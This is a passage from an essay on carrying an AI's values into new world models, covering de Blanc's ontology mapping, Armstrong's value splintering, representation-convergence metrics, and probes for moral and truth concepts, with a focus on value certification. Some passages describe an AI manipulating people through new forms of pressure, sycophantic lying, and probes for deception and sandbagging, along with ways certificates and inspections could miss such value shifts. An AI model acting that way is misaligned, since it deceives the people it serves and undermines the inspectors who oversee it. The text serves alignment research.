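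The agent has an old model $O_0$, with a utility $U_0$ for each state, and a new model $O_1$ with no utilities. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. A new state may have no exact counterpart, so $\phi$ gives a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state $s$ is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by $\phi$:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\, U_0(r).$$

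He wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone has labelled the states. If the models are identical apart from their labels, $\phi$ should pair up the corresponding states, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. To get this, he adds a second map from old states to new ones, written here as $\psi$, and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. Take a state in the new model, translate it with $\phi$, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back with $\psi$. This should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar observations. De Blanc therefore chooses $\phi$ and $\psi$ to minimize

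$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. The utilities do not appear anywhere in this expression. They enter only after the minimization has fixed $\phi$.

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end, or perhaps stand one step short of it, and finds any other answer counterintuitive.

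His program started from random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more. It got stuck in several local optima, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. That map matches the two new ends with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second cell, and the new fourth cell with the old third. It splits the new middle cell between the old second and third cells, with weights 0.503 and 0.496. The new right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other new cell gets 0, as he had hoped.

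This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. Suppose instead that its goal had been to stand in the third cell of the old corridor, two steps from the left end and one step from the right. De Blanc's map would give the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. That suits an owner who wanted the agent one step from the right end, but an owner who wanted it two steps from the left end would want it in the middle cell. These two wishes picked out the same cell in the old corridor, so the agent had no reason to distinguish them, and nobody can tell from the structure of the two models which one the owner had.

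De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly restores it. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the new middle cell, which has no counterpart in the old model, is preserved worst. It comes back as itself only 28% of the time and otherwise nearly always as one of its neighbours.

He calls his method ad hoc and says it applies only to a certain class of models and takes too much computation to use on large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, and when a model is continuous. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, since an agent meant to serve human values may need to do the same.

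### The value of a stored copy

A smaller example shows where the translated values come from. Suppose an AI's old model has two states for a person, "alive" with a value of 1 and "dead" with a value of 0. Its new model adds a third, "stored copy", for someone whose body has died but whose scanned mind remains on a server. The AI messages the person every day. Living people always answer and dead people never do. The server's operators run the copy three days out of ten, so it answers 30% of the time.

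Let $\phi$ give the copy a weight of $w$ on "alive" and $1-w$ on "dead". After translation, the old model predicts an answer with probability $w$. The term $D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi)$, which compares the observations that the two models predict, is zero when $w = 0.3$. The copy's value is then

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3.$$

The 0.3 is the share of days on which the copy answers messages. If the operators ran it on six days out of ten, its value would be 0.6, and if they ran it every day, it would be worth as much as a living person. The only preferences in the calculation are the two values for "alive" and "dead". The result would be 0.3 whether the person regarded storage as survival or as death.

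The figure also depends on technical choices. If the AI has only one possible action and each of the three states persists from day to day, minimizing all of de Blanc's terms together gives the copy a weight of about 0.12 instead of 0.3. The transition terms are smaller when the copy is matched mostly with a single old state, because $\psi$ can then recover it more easily.

If all 999 copies in the running example were of this part-time kind and the AI used their values as claims, the woman and her copies would get 23% of the region with a weight of 0.3 per copy and about 11% with a weight of 0.12. Either figure would be hard to defend to the other 999 claimants or to the copies.

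### Splintering and extrapolation

De Blanc describes a clean switch between two models. Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats such switches as the extreme case of a common phenomenon he calls model splintering, in which features and concepts that were valid in one world model break down in the move to another. When a goal, reward or preference becomes invalid as a result, he calls it value splintering. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to carry a concept from one world model to another, and value extrapolation is the same attempt with a value, preference or goal.

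In the 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong described a continuum that runs from a car painted a new colour to a change of ontology. The repainted car is obviously still a car. In physics, the concept of energy changed with relativity but had essentially one successor. Temperature has at least two successors, since physicists define it through energy and entropy, while neuroscientists study the feeling of hot and cold that the word first described. The ancient elements of air and fire have no real successor in physics, although the old prediction that a rock will sink in a pond still holds. At the far end, it can be unclear what to do at all.

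Like de Blanc, Armstrong uses a map from the new model to the old. Let $q$ take any situation $e$, as the new model describes it, to the description that the old model would have given. If $R$ is a reward defined on the old descriptions, then a new reward $R^*$ is a legitimate continuation of it when

$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

for every situation that the old model covered. Many different rewards satisfy this condition. Roughly speaking, $R$ has splintered when two reasonably simple continuations disagree about the situations that the new model adds. Counting people by bodies, by streams of experience, or by memories and character are three such continuations of our ordinary way of counting. De Blanc's procedure would settle on one set of values for the copies. Armstrong's definition only establishes that there is a choice to make.

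The restriction to simple continuations matters because anyone can invent absurd ones. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked about a man who wants a large bank balance. This wish could continue unchanged, or it could become a wish for a small balance once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong would ignore reversals like this unless something in the man's behaviour or statements pointed to them. He agreed that, in principle, models splinter constantly and the possible continuations keep multiplying, but he thinks the number of acceptable ones does not grow.

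When several sensible continuations remain, Armstrong suggests combining them conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores, so that a disaster according to any one of them counts heavily. This works well for goods that can coexist, such as art and human lives. He describes it as a placeholder and says that it does not work for values that are strictly opposed. Dividing the region is close to such a case, because any share that goes to a copy comes from someone else. Combining the continuations would produce a compromise that people might not accept on reflection.

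### How explanations compete for a new case

Concepts can also change gradually as people find better explanations, and *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) gives a formal account of this. The paper asks whether an AI could discover human concepts from raw experience without supervision, starting from the fact that those concepts change. For a time, Greek astronomers had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, which turned out to be one planet, Venus. Pluto used to be classed as a planet and no longer is.

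Hu measures information by Kolmogorov complexity. $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also read $y$. Suppose that an agent's whole experience is a string $I$, which it divides into two parts, $P_1$ and $P_2$. Hu treats the parts as concepts if any one of the three strings can be recovered from the other two, apart from a small error term. This keeps a concept tied to the experience it came from. He judges a division by its excess information,

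$$\Delta = K(P_1) + K(P_2) - K(I),$$

which is the extra length needed to describe the parts separately. It is small when the parts share little content and add nothing that was not in the experience.

When new information $X$ arrives that either concept could absorb, the agent compares the excess information in the two cases. If each enlarged concept would simply contain $X$, the agent need only compare $K(X \mid P_1)$ with $K(X \mid P_2)$, and $X$ goes to the concept that gives the shorter description of it. Repeating this step moves the boundaries between concepts, and part of one concept can break away when another describes it more briefly. Two concepts remain distinct only while neither can describe the other's content decisively better than the other can. Once astronomers know the orbit of Venus, they can describe sightings of the evening star briefly from those of the morning star,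 so they have little reason to keep two concepts.

No program can compute $K$ exactly, so Hu replaces it with the description lengths that real compressors achieve. For text, he uses a language model, and a word with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. These lengths are upper bounds on $K$, so a better compressor may later reverse an assignment. He suggests moving a boundary only when the advantage is larger than the likely error. His account of merging is less complete. If one concept is assigned nearly everything, he proposes building it into the shared base model and restarting the competition, but he leaves a general theory of such events for other work.

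Suppose that $X$ is the record of a copied mind's first year. The concept of a person shortens the description of the copy's letters and conversations, while the concept of software shortens the description of her backups and version numbers. If the whole record takes 40,000 bits to describe given the concept of a person and 55,000 given the concept of software, she counts as a person. If an engineer later finds a way to predict her conversations from her code, and the description given software falls to 35,000 bits, she counts as software.

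Hu does not offer this as a way to decide what matters morally, and it would be a poor one, because the engineer's discovery changes how well people can predict the copy but not what deletion would mean to her. The stakes are also higher than in astronomy, where people can change their minds about Pluto again without harming anything. An AI that deleted the copy while she counted as software could not make up for it by later reclassifying her as a person.

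### Why values are harder to carry over than facts

De Blanc and Hu both choose a translation by how well it predicts or describes the world, which is a sensible test for factual concepts. Armstrong argues that goals need something more. In *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026), he points out that goals such as saving lives or making money refer to features of a model rather than to physical reality. He doubts that anyone could define "human" or "suffering" for all possible futures, down to quantum fields. Yet "prevent human suffering" is a meaningful instruction, because people know what it means in typical situations and have some idea of how to extend it. He lists uploaded minds, imperfect uploads and hive minds among the things that would blur moral categories.

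Armstrong's follow-up of 31 August 2026, *Value generalisation Theory of Change: putting it into practice*, states the asymmetry as Claim K. He expects that the ability to carry values into new models would also help an AI carry over factual concepts, but he doubts the reverse. Scientists can drop a concept when it stops being useful. They refined the concept of heat but abandoned vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force, and biology did not need a replacement. An AI instructed to avoid human suffering cannot drop "suffering" in the same way, because without the concept it would have no instruction left to follow. If its new model contains only quantum fields, it has to work out which arrangements of them count as suffering.

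Armstrong adds that an agent with unlimited observations and computing power could work out every empirical fact, but extending values involves moral choices that observation cannot settle. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, makes a related distinction in *Value systematization*. People organizing their beliefs into a simpler system balance simplicity against fit with the data, but with values they balance it against preserving the values they already have, which Ngo calls conservatism. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which covers many of those intuitions.

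Conservatism gives little guidance about the copies, because all three ways of counting people preserve our existing verdicts. Only simplicity is left to distinguish them, and there is no particular reason to expect that we would endorse the simplest rule on reflection.

People sometimes drop values, but an AI that dropped one on their behalf would be deciding for them. Few Europeans today think that an insult to their honour calls for a duel, for example, and they gave up this idea themselves.

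In the interview, Armstrong denied that there is a true essence of human value for an AI to recover. If there were one, he said, an AI could in theory reach it. Without one, he sees no theoretical guarantee of either success or failure, and he considers the difficulty of extrapolation more of an experimental question. He has begun with simple image classifiers. He also said he did not know whether his own formalism would be useful except as a tool for thinking.

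### A certificate from before the change

Suppose inspectors certified the AI while its model contained only "alive" and "dead", after confirming that its utilities were $U_0$ and that it acted on them. Once the AI adopts the new model, it acts on $U_0$ combined with the map $\phi$, which the certificate doesn't cover. Two AIs with identical utilities could pass the same inspection and then value the stored copy at 0.3 and 0.12, because one fits $\phi$ to observations alone and the other uses all of de Blanc's terms.

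Repeating the inspection after the change would not reveal this. In the example, $\phi$ matches "alive" with "alive" and "dead" with "dead", so the AI's verdicts on all the old cases stay the same, and the inspectors' 3,000 familiar cases would give another clean result. Under Armstrong's condition, every continuation of the old reward passes such a test by definition.

The inspectors could instead examine the translation before it happens. De Blanc imagined that programmers would specify a family of possible models and the agent would have utilities for all of them before anyone turned it on. Inspectors could then look up the value of a stored copy, show people that it is 0.3 and ask whether they accept it. People would answer without any experience of copies, but they would know about the choice. This works only for models someone can write down in advance, and an AI might discover something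 nobody had imagined. It is also much harder with a neural network, which does not come with a list of states or a written utility function.

Another option is to make the certificate expire when the AI's model changes. Models splinter constantly, so the inspectors would need to know which changes are serious enough to end the certificate. De Blanc's map offers one possible warning sign. A repainted car would have nearly all its weight on one old state, while the stored copy's weight is split between two states with very different values. Inspectors could review any case with such a split. But they would miss a copy that the operators run every day, which gets its full weight on "alive" because it answers every message, and a copy that is never run, which gets its full weight on "dead". The AI would record no doubt about either copy, although people might disagree strongly with both answers.

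Inspectors might also certify the AI's skill at extending concepts, so that the certificate would not depend on any one world model. Reading the AI's written reasoning would probably not be enough to assess this skill. In the discussion of *Value generalisation 2* on LessWrong, one participant argued that people do not recognize an unfamiliar kind of situation by thinking it through in words. Transcripts of good moral reasoning would help mainly with the later stage of weighing the relevant concepts and reaching a verdict.

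Finally, the AI could consult people whenever its model changed in a way that affected their interests. For this to work, it would have to inform them fairly and not pressure them improperly. *Value generalisation theory of change* argues that an AI would have to extend its concepts of fair information and improper pressure too. Our present idea of pressure may not clearly include future ways of influencing people, and an AI that shared only our present values would see nothing wrong with using them. It could steer people towards an answer about whether a stored copy is alive, then ask them the question, without violating any concept that the inspectors had certified.

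## Measurements of whether models share concepts with one another and with people

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems give conditions under which a translation between two minds' concepts must exist, and de Blanc's procedure constructs one for small models. Neither shows how similar the concepts of real networks are. Researchers can study that similarity by running the same inputs through many networks and comparing the activations. Similarities between networks with different designs and training data would be evidence for Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis.

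### How to score the similarity of two networks

One network may turn a photograph into a list of 1,000 numbers and another into a list of 4,000, and the tenth number on one list has nothing to do with the tenth on the other. Researchers therefore compare relations between inputs. If $f$ is the function that turns an input into its list of numbers, the similarity of two inputs within a network is the inner product

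$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle,$$

which is large when the two lists have high and low values in the same places. Calculating this for every pair of inputs gives one table of similarities per network, and researchers can compare two such tables however long the original lists were.

A common score uses nearest neighbours. For each of $n$ inputs, take the $k$ inputs most similar to it in network $X$. Call this set $A_i$ for input number $i$, and call the matching set in network $Y$ $B_i$. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both sets:

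$$S = \frac{|A_1 \cap B_1| + |A_2 \cap B_2| + \dots + |A_n \cap B_n|}{nk}.$$

If a wedding photograph has ten neighbours in each network and four of them appear in both sets, its score is 0.4. The order of the neighbours and their distances from the photograph do not affect the score.

Global spectral measures use the whole table. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which gives a score between 0 and 1 for how well the two tables match. If two networks placed the same photographs nearest to each wedding, but one placed weddings as a group close to funerals and the other placed them close to birthday parties, their neighbour score would be high and their CKA lower.

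### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) drew on these measures to propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained on different tasks and kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's cave, with the training data as the shadows on the wall and the networks recovering more and more of the world that casts them.

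"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) compared how 78 vision models represented photographs of places. Models that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from one another in many ways. The paper then compared vision models given photographs from Wikipedia with models trained only on text and given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the photographs that the vision models represented as similar.

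Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized case, in which a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. At the optimum, the inner product of two observations $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant,

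$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance. If images and text both record the same events without losing information, these frequencies are the same in both, so a network trained on either would learn the same table of similarities. Huh and colleagues tested this with colours and found that similarities calculated from images and from text were both close to how people perceive colours.

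Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, question whether this argument explains the similarity of real models. The frequencies may differ between datasets, and it is unclear how they relate to language models, which do not learn by sorting pairs.

Huh and colleagues found that the highest neighbour score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, which means that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. They left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. They also noted that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and two models can converge only as far as their inputs contain the same information. Much of the concept of human interests concerns promises, rights and expectations, which no photograph shows either.

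### Correcting the scores for chance

Even unrelated networks score above zero on these measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger networks get higher scores without being more alike. One is width, the length of the list of numbers a network produces for each input. If each of 1,000 inputs gets a list of 8,000 random numbers, every input is about equally dissimilar to every other, so two tables of these dissimilarities look alike even though neither contains any information. For CKA, this spurious similarity grows roughly with the ratio of width to the number of inputs. The chance level of the neighbour score is only $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

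Depth can also inflate the reported similarity between networks, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 30 and 24 layers give 720 comparisons, and the highest of 720 chance scores is, on average, higher than the highest of 20.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs so that each photograph goes with the wrong caption, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores chance alone produces. They take the level $\tau$ that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time and rescale the observed score:

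$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

For example, correcting for chance would lower a raw CKA of 0.60 to 0.20 if chance could produce 0.50, but would lower a neighbour score of 0.16 only to 0.14 if chance could produce 0.02.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 1,024 captioned photographs and 204 pairs of language and vision models, following the 2024 protocol. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on a common global layout. They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. They also found no agreement on the distances between neighbours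 after removing the effect of chance.

*Convergence Without Understanding*, a 2026 study, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found a more basic reason to distrust raw CKA. Untrained networks with random weights had higher CKA scores than the trained models, so much of the apparent agreement must come from the networks' design. The trained models also reasoned differently despite having similar representations.

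You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute the conclusion that convergence is only local. They point out that the neighbour score records which inputs are related, whereas CKA depends on how strongly they are related, so the two measures differ in more than scale. For a fairer comparison, they link all 1,024 inputs into a tree with the smallest possible total length for each network, then count how many of the 1,023 links the two trees share. This measure also rose with capability after the correction for chance. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968.

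That agreement is less surprising because a shortest tree always contains the link from each input to its single nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The new measure is therefore not independent of the old one, but the result does show that convergence extends beyond small clusters.

You and colleagues then asked how closely the distances agree on the links that two networks share. They multiplied each shared link by a weight

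$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and $\tau$ now sets how much mismatch they tolerate. A 10% mismatch gives a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost zero at $\tau = 0.01$. At these settings, the neighbour scores kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of their original value, and the tree scores fell at much the same rate.

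Scores have to fall as the requirement gets stricter, so the 5.8% alone is weak evidence. As a rough calculation, if the mismatches follow an exponential distribution, all three figures fit an average mismatch of about 17%. Whether that is small depends on how much distances vary within each network, and they often vary little in spaces with thousands of dimensions. It is more informative that the rise in scores with capability flattened as You and colleagues required closer agreement on distance. More capable models agree more about which things are alike, but there is much less sign of growing agreement about how similar those things are.

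### Inputs far from the training data

All these scores were measured on ordinary photographs and captions. Bangachev and colleagues write that if the inputs are far from anything in training, "we can hardly expect any non-trivial alignment". They did not test this, but they cite another group's method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which uses the same idea.

They did test how agreement between text models depends on a word's frequency. They compared models on the most frequent English words in groups of 500, from more to less common. The models agreed less on the neighbours of rarer words, and the decline was close to linear in $f^{-1/2}$, where $f$ is the word's frequency. Estimation errors usually scale this way, so a word a hundred times rarer would have about ten times the noise. The pattern held when they used only words of one part of speech, or only words that every model reads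 as a single unit. Their largest models had four billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier systems have.

However, rarity is a poor measure of whether a case lacks precedent. The legal term "escheat" is rare but has a settled meaning, which a model with too little data could learn from more text. "Copy" and "person" are common words, but nobody has settled whether a copied mind is a person, and more text of the existing kind would not settle it.

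*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models that represent molecules, materials and proteins. Most of the models that work from the positions of atoms had trained on a large set of materials. On those materials, the best models were closely aligned and weak ones differed from one another. On large molecules very unlike the materials, neighbour agreement fell, but global agreement rose because nearly all the models represented the molecules in much the same way, leaving out information needed to describe them. They predicted the molecules' energies poorly and in similar ways. The models grouped by architecture on these molecules, but by training data on the familiar materials.

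Models that agree on unfamiliar inputs may therefore share a blind spot. If several AIs agreed that the copies in the running example were not claimants, inspectors would have to check whether the AIs could represent the difference between a copied mind and a copied file.

The chemistry study also includes a small example of the certification problem. A model called MACE-OFF predicted energies well on a standard set of small molecules, but its representations of them were unlike those of the other strong models. On a broader and more varied benchmark, one of those other models did substantially better. Edamadaka and colleagues consider this consistent with MACE-OFF having learned something that transfers less well. In this one case, comparing representations revealed a possible weakness that the standard test did not.

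There is also evidence that agreement between models can hold when the inputs change. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) describes a linear map from one language model's late-stage representations to another's. A map fitted on Wikipedia articles and film reviews still recovered most of the accuracy on unrelated classification tasks, and a few dozen to about a hundred examples from the task itself closed most of the remaining gap. This is good evidence that the correspondence between two models does not have to be learned separately for each task. However, the tasks were new only to the map, since both models had presumably read a great deal of similar text.

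### Brains, abstract words and what comes to mind

Models could match one another without matching people, but in vision the two kinds of match seem to go together. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compares vision models with recordings of brain activity in people viewing natural images. The models whose representations were closer to the brain responses were also closer to one another, and they generalized better. The result for colours also suggests that the two go together. People and vision models both have to pick out objects from patterns of light, so it is plausible that they arrive at similar solutions.

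The results are different for abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated two psychological experiments on 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. In the first, the participant reads an abstract noun and lists four properties, situations or associations that come to mind. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity. Coders then sort the answers into four categories: sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations.

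The first experiment used 293 nouns, and the researchers ran each model ten times. For each category, they correlated a model's mentions of it across the words with people's mentions, then averaged the four correlations. The best model reached about 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two separate groups of people would reach about 0.97. The second experiment used 236 abstract words, half of them emotion words, with five properties per word and a different set of categories. The best models reached about 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people.

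Models gave far more verbal associations than people and far fewer inner states and emotions. Larger models did no better. In both experiments the three frontier models named above correlated much more with one another than with people, although three different companies had built them.

These numbers probably overstate the gap between a model and an individual person, because the human figures compare group averages and one person's four answers vary a lot. This would not explain why the models all lean towards verbal associations. The coding method does not seem to be responsible either. Another AI model sorted the answers, but when the researchers recoded three models' output by hand, the average correlation changed by only about 0.014.

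A third experiment complicates this result. The models rated how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 dimensions, such as emotion, morality and colour. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. The researchers also found features inside two small models that tracked most of these dimensions, many with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. They conclude that the models have much of the relevant knowledge but do not use it as people do when they generate associations freely.

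This matters for a value certificate because inspection is more like the rating task. Inspectors would ask whether an act harms someone, or use a probe to look for a concept they had already named. An AI that manages storage space might never be asked what deletion would mean to a particular copy, so whether the copy's fear affects the decision would depend on what the AI considers unprompted. The experiments show that a model's answers to direct questions can be a poor guide to the concepts it uses without them. They do not show that an AI would overlook the copy's fear, since listing associations is different from making decisions, and people who associate different things with "justice" may still agree about which verdicts are just.

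### From shared neighbours to "human interests"

Evidence of convergence gives some hope that an AI would have a usable concept of human interests. People write constantly about pain, fairness and loss, so representing them should help a model predict text. It is less clear what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the existing evidence fits a much weaker claim than the Platonic one, namely that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Those datasets consist largely of photographs and text made by people. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could itself produce convergence.

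If shared data and design explain the agreement, it is weak evidence of whether a mind of another kind would agree with us. Shared data and design would also limit how much inspectors could learn by checking one AI against others. If five models all gave the same answer about whether a copied person was a claimant, but had the same habits of association, as *The Grounding Gap* suggests, their answers would provide little more evidence than one model's answer.

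Copied minds also raise a problem with the data, because nobody has lived beside one, though novelists and philosophers have written about them at length. In the idealized mathematics, the similarities a network learns reflect how often things occur together in its data. For copied minds, that would mean how often they occur together in stories and thought experiments. Two AIs trained on the same texts could therefore represent a copied person as similar to exactly the same things, and their agreement would reflect what writers have imagined.

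A high score could hide complete disagreement about copied minds, just as the averages in the theorems could. If one description of a copied mind were added to the 1,024 test inputs and none of its neighbours matched, the score would fall by less than a thousandth of its value.

Suppose instead that we could draw up a similar table of human judgments, and that in both tables the copy's two closest precedents are a patient who wakes from a coma with her memories intact and a backup of a computer file. The neighbour score is then 1, even if the copy is slightly closer to the patient in our table and slightly closer to the backup in the AI's. But if each side treats the copy like its closest precedent, we would give her a share of the region and the AI would not. A mismatch in distance of around 17% could produce this reversal whenever the two precedents are almost equally close.

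Inspectors could look for such reversals by asking people whether a copied mind is more like the patient or the backup, making the same comparison in the AI's activations, and repeating this for many precedents. People may find these comparisons easier to make than deciding who deserves a share. The comparisons would also show which precedent the AI relies on, and people could then argue about whether it is the right one.

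## Experiments on concepts read from activations

Inspectors writing a value certificate would look for one named concept in a model and examine what the model does with it, rather than compare the model's whole table of similarities with ours. Several groups have examined concepts of human wellbeing and moral categories in this way.

### Wellbeing and morality inside language models

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models acquire a concept of wellbeing just by learning from text. It used about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral test cases that crowdworkers wrote and ranked. The task is to pick the more pleasant scenario in each pair. In one pair, someone eats either an apple or a detergent pod because it looked tasty. The researchers turned each scenario into a list of numbers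 with an OpenAI model built for that purpose. They found the single direction along which the lists varied most, and used the crowdworkers' rankings only to learn which end of it was the pleasant one and where to put the threshold.

This one direction gave the right answer for 73.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. An older model that other researchers trained on the whole set of pairs reached 74.6%. With 300 directions, accuracy rose to 81.84%. So a model can learn a good deal about pleasure and pain from text alone, although Freire and colleagues note that a dataset built to isolate pleasantness already provides some supervision. The cases were also familiar by design. Crowdworkers ranked them from the viewpoint of a typical person in the United States, and a second group removed those that caused substantial disagreement, so a question about copied minds would probably have been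 removed.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five separate moral concepts from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account on which moral judgment draws on concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven base models, trained only to predict text, and the seven chat models made from them by further training. For each concern, they averaged a model's activations over about 200 scenarios that illustrate it and subtracted the average over contrasting scenarios to get a direction $v$. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern lay further along $v$ than comparison posts.

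Labelled posts scored higher on average than comparison posts in all 35 combinations of base model and concern, but the gaps were modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a labelled post would score above a comparison post about 55% of the time for the smallest gap and 69% for the largest. Each gap was also measured at whichever layer separated the posts best. Yu and colleagues describe the models' encoding of moral concepts as "isomorphic to human judgment", but the scores overlap too much to support that description. The results do show that the concepts are present before anyone trains a model to behave morally.

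The further training strengthened the separation for care by 0.35 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but weakened all five concepts in a Qwen model of similar size. A certificate for a base model would therefore provide little evidence about the chat model made from it.

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) also used ETHICS, which has separate sections on rules, consequences, character, justice and common sense. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, probes reached 95% accuracy on character and 84% on consequences. The researchers then tested each probe on the other sections. A probe trained on rules got 67% of the character cases right, and one trained on common sense got 51% of the justice cases right, which is close to guessing. The probes remained highly confident when they were wrong, so their confidence scores would not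 have helped an inspector find the errors.

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning. The probes' predictions for the old and new wordings were only weakly correlated, so the probes had at least partly learned how each section of ETHICS phrases its cases.

### Probes on data unlike their training data

Researchers have studied this problem most closely for truth, since it is easier to agree on which statements are true than on which acts are harmful. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early warning from Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that probes for truth failed on negated statements. A probe that correctly classifies "Paris is in France" but misclassifies "Paris is not in Spain" has probably learned something that only correlates with truth.

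Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the probe tends to rank the examples backwards. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and also worked well on the other four.

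Nearly all the probes failed on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, with scores of about 0.55. In another dataset, the prompts told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected false statements. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it had evidently learned something closer to "what the user expects". In ordinary conversation, the true answer and the expected answer are nearly always the same, just as counting bodies and counting streams of experience nearly always give the same number of people.

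When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on all of them, so there was a general direction for truth that the narrower training had missed. This is encouraging for certificates, but finding the direction required labelled examples of the unusual lies. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible and warn that "coverage is never guaranteed".

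Perfect transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography detected lies about science and history with a score of 1.000. But each subject had only twelve facts, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template the lies shared. Inspectors who wrote all their test cases in one style could likewise mistake a probe that detects the style for one that detects the concept.

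*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) suggests a partial remedy. Yoo and Skapars found that a probe tends to put weight on directions that encode surface features of its training set. When they restricted it to a few well-chosen directions, it detected new kinds of deception almost as well as a probe trained on those kinds. To choose directions without labels from the new data, they had a language model read examples for each direction and judge whether it captured deception in general. This closed 78% of the gap on a test about insider trading but only 25% on one about deliberately underperforming. Nobody could have known which result to expect without labelled cases of the new kind.

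Inspectors could not assume a probe that works well on one AI would work as well on another. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) moved probes for ethical reasoning between models and found that they performed 32.5% to 47.6% worse than probes trained on each target model.

### Two directions that almost coincide

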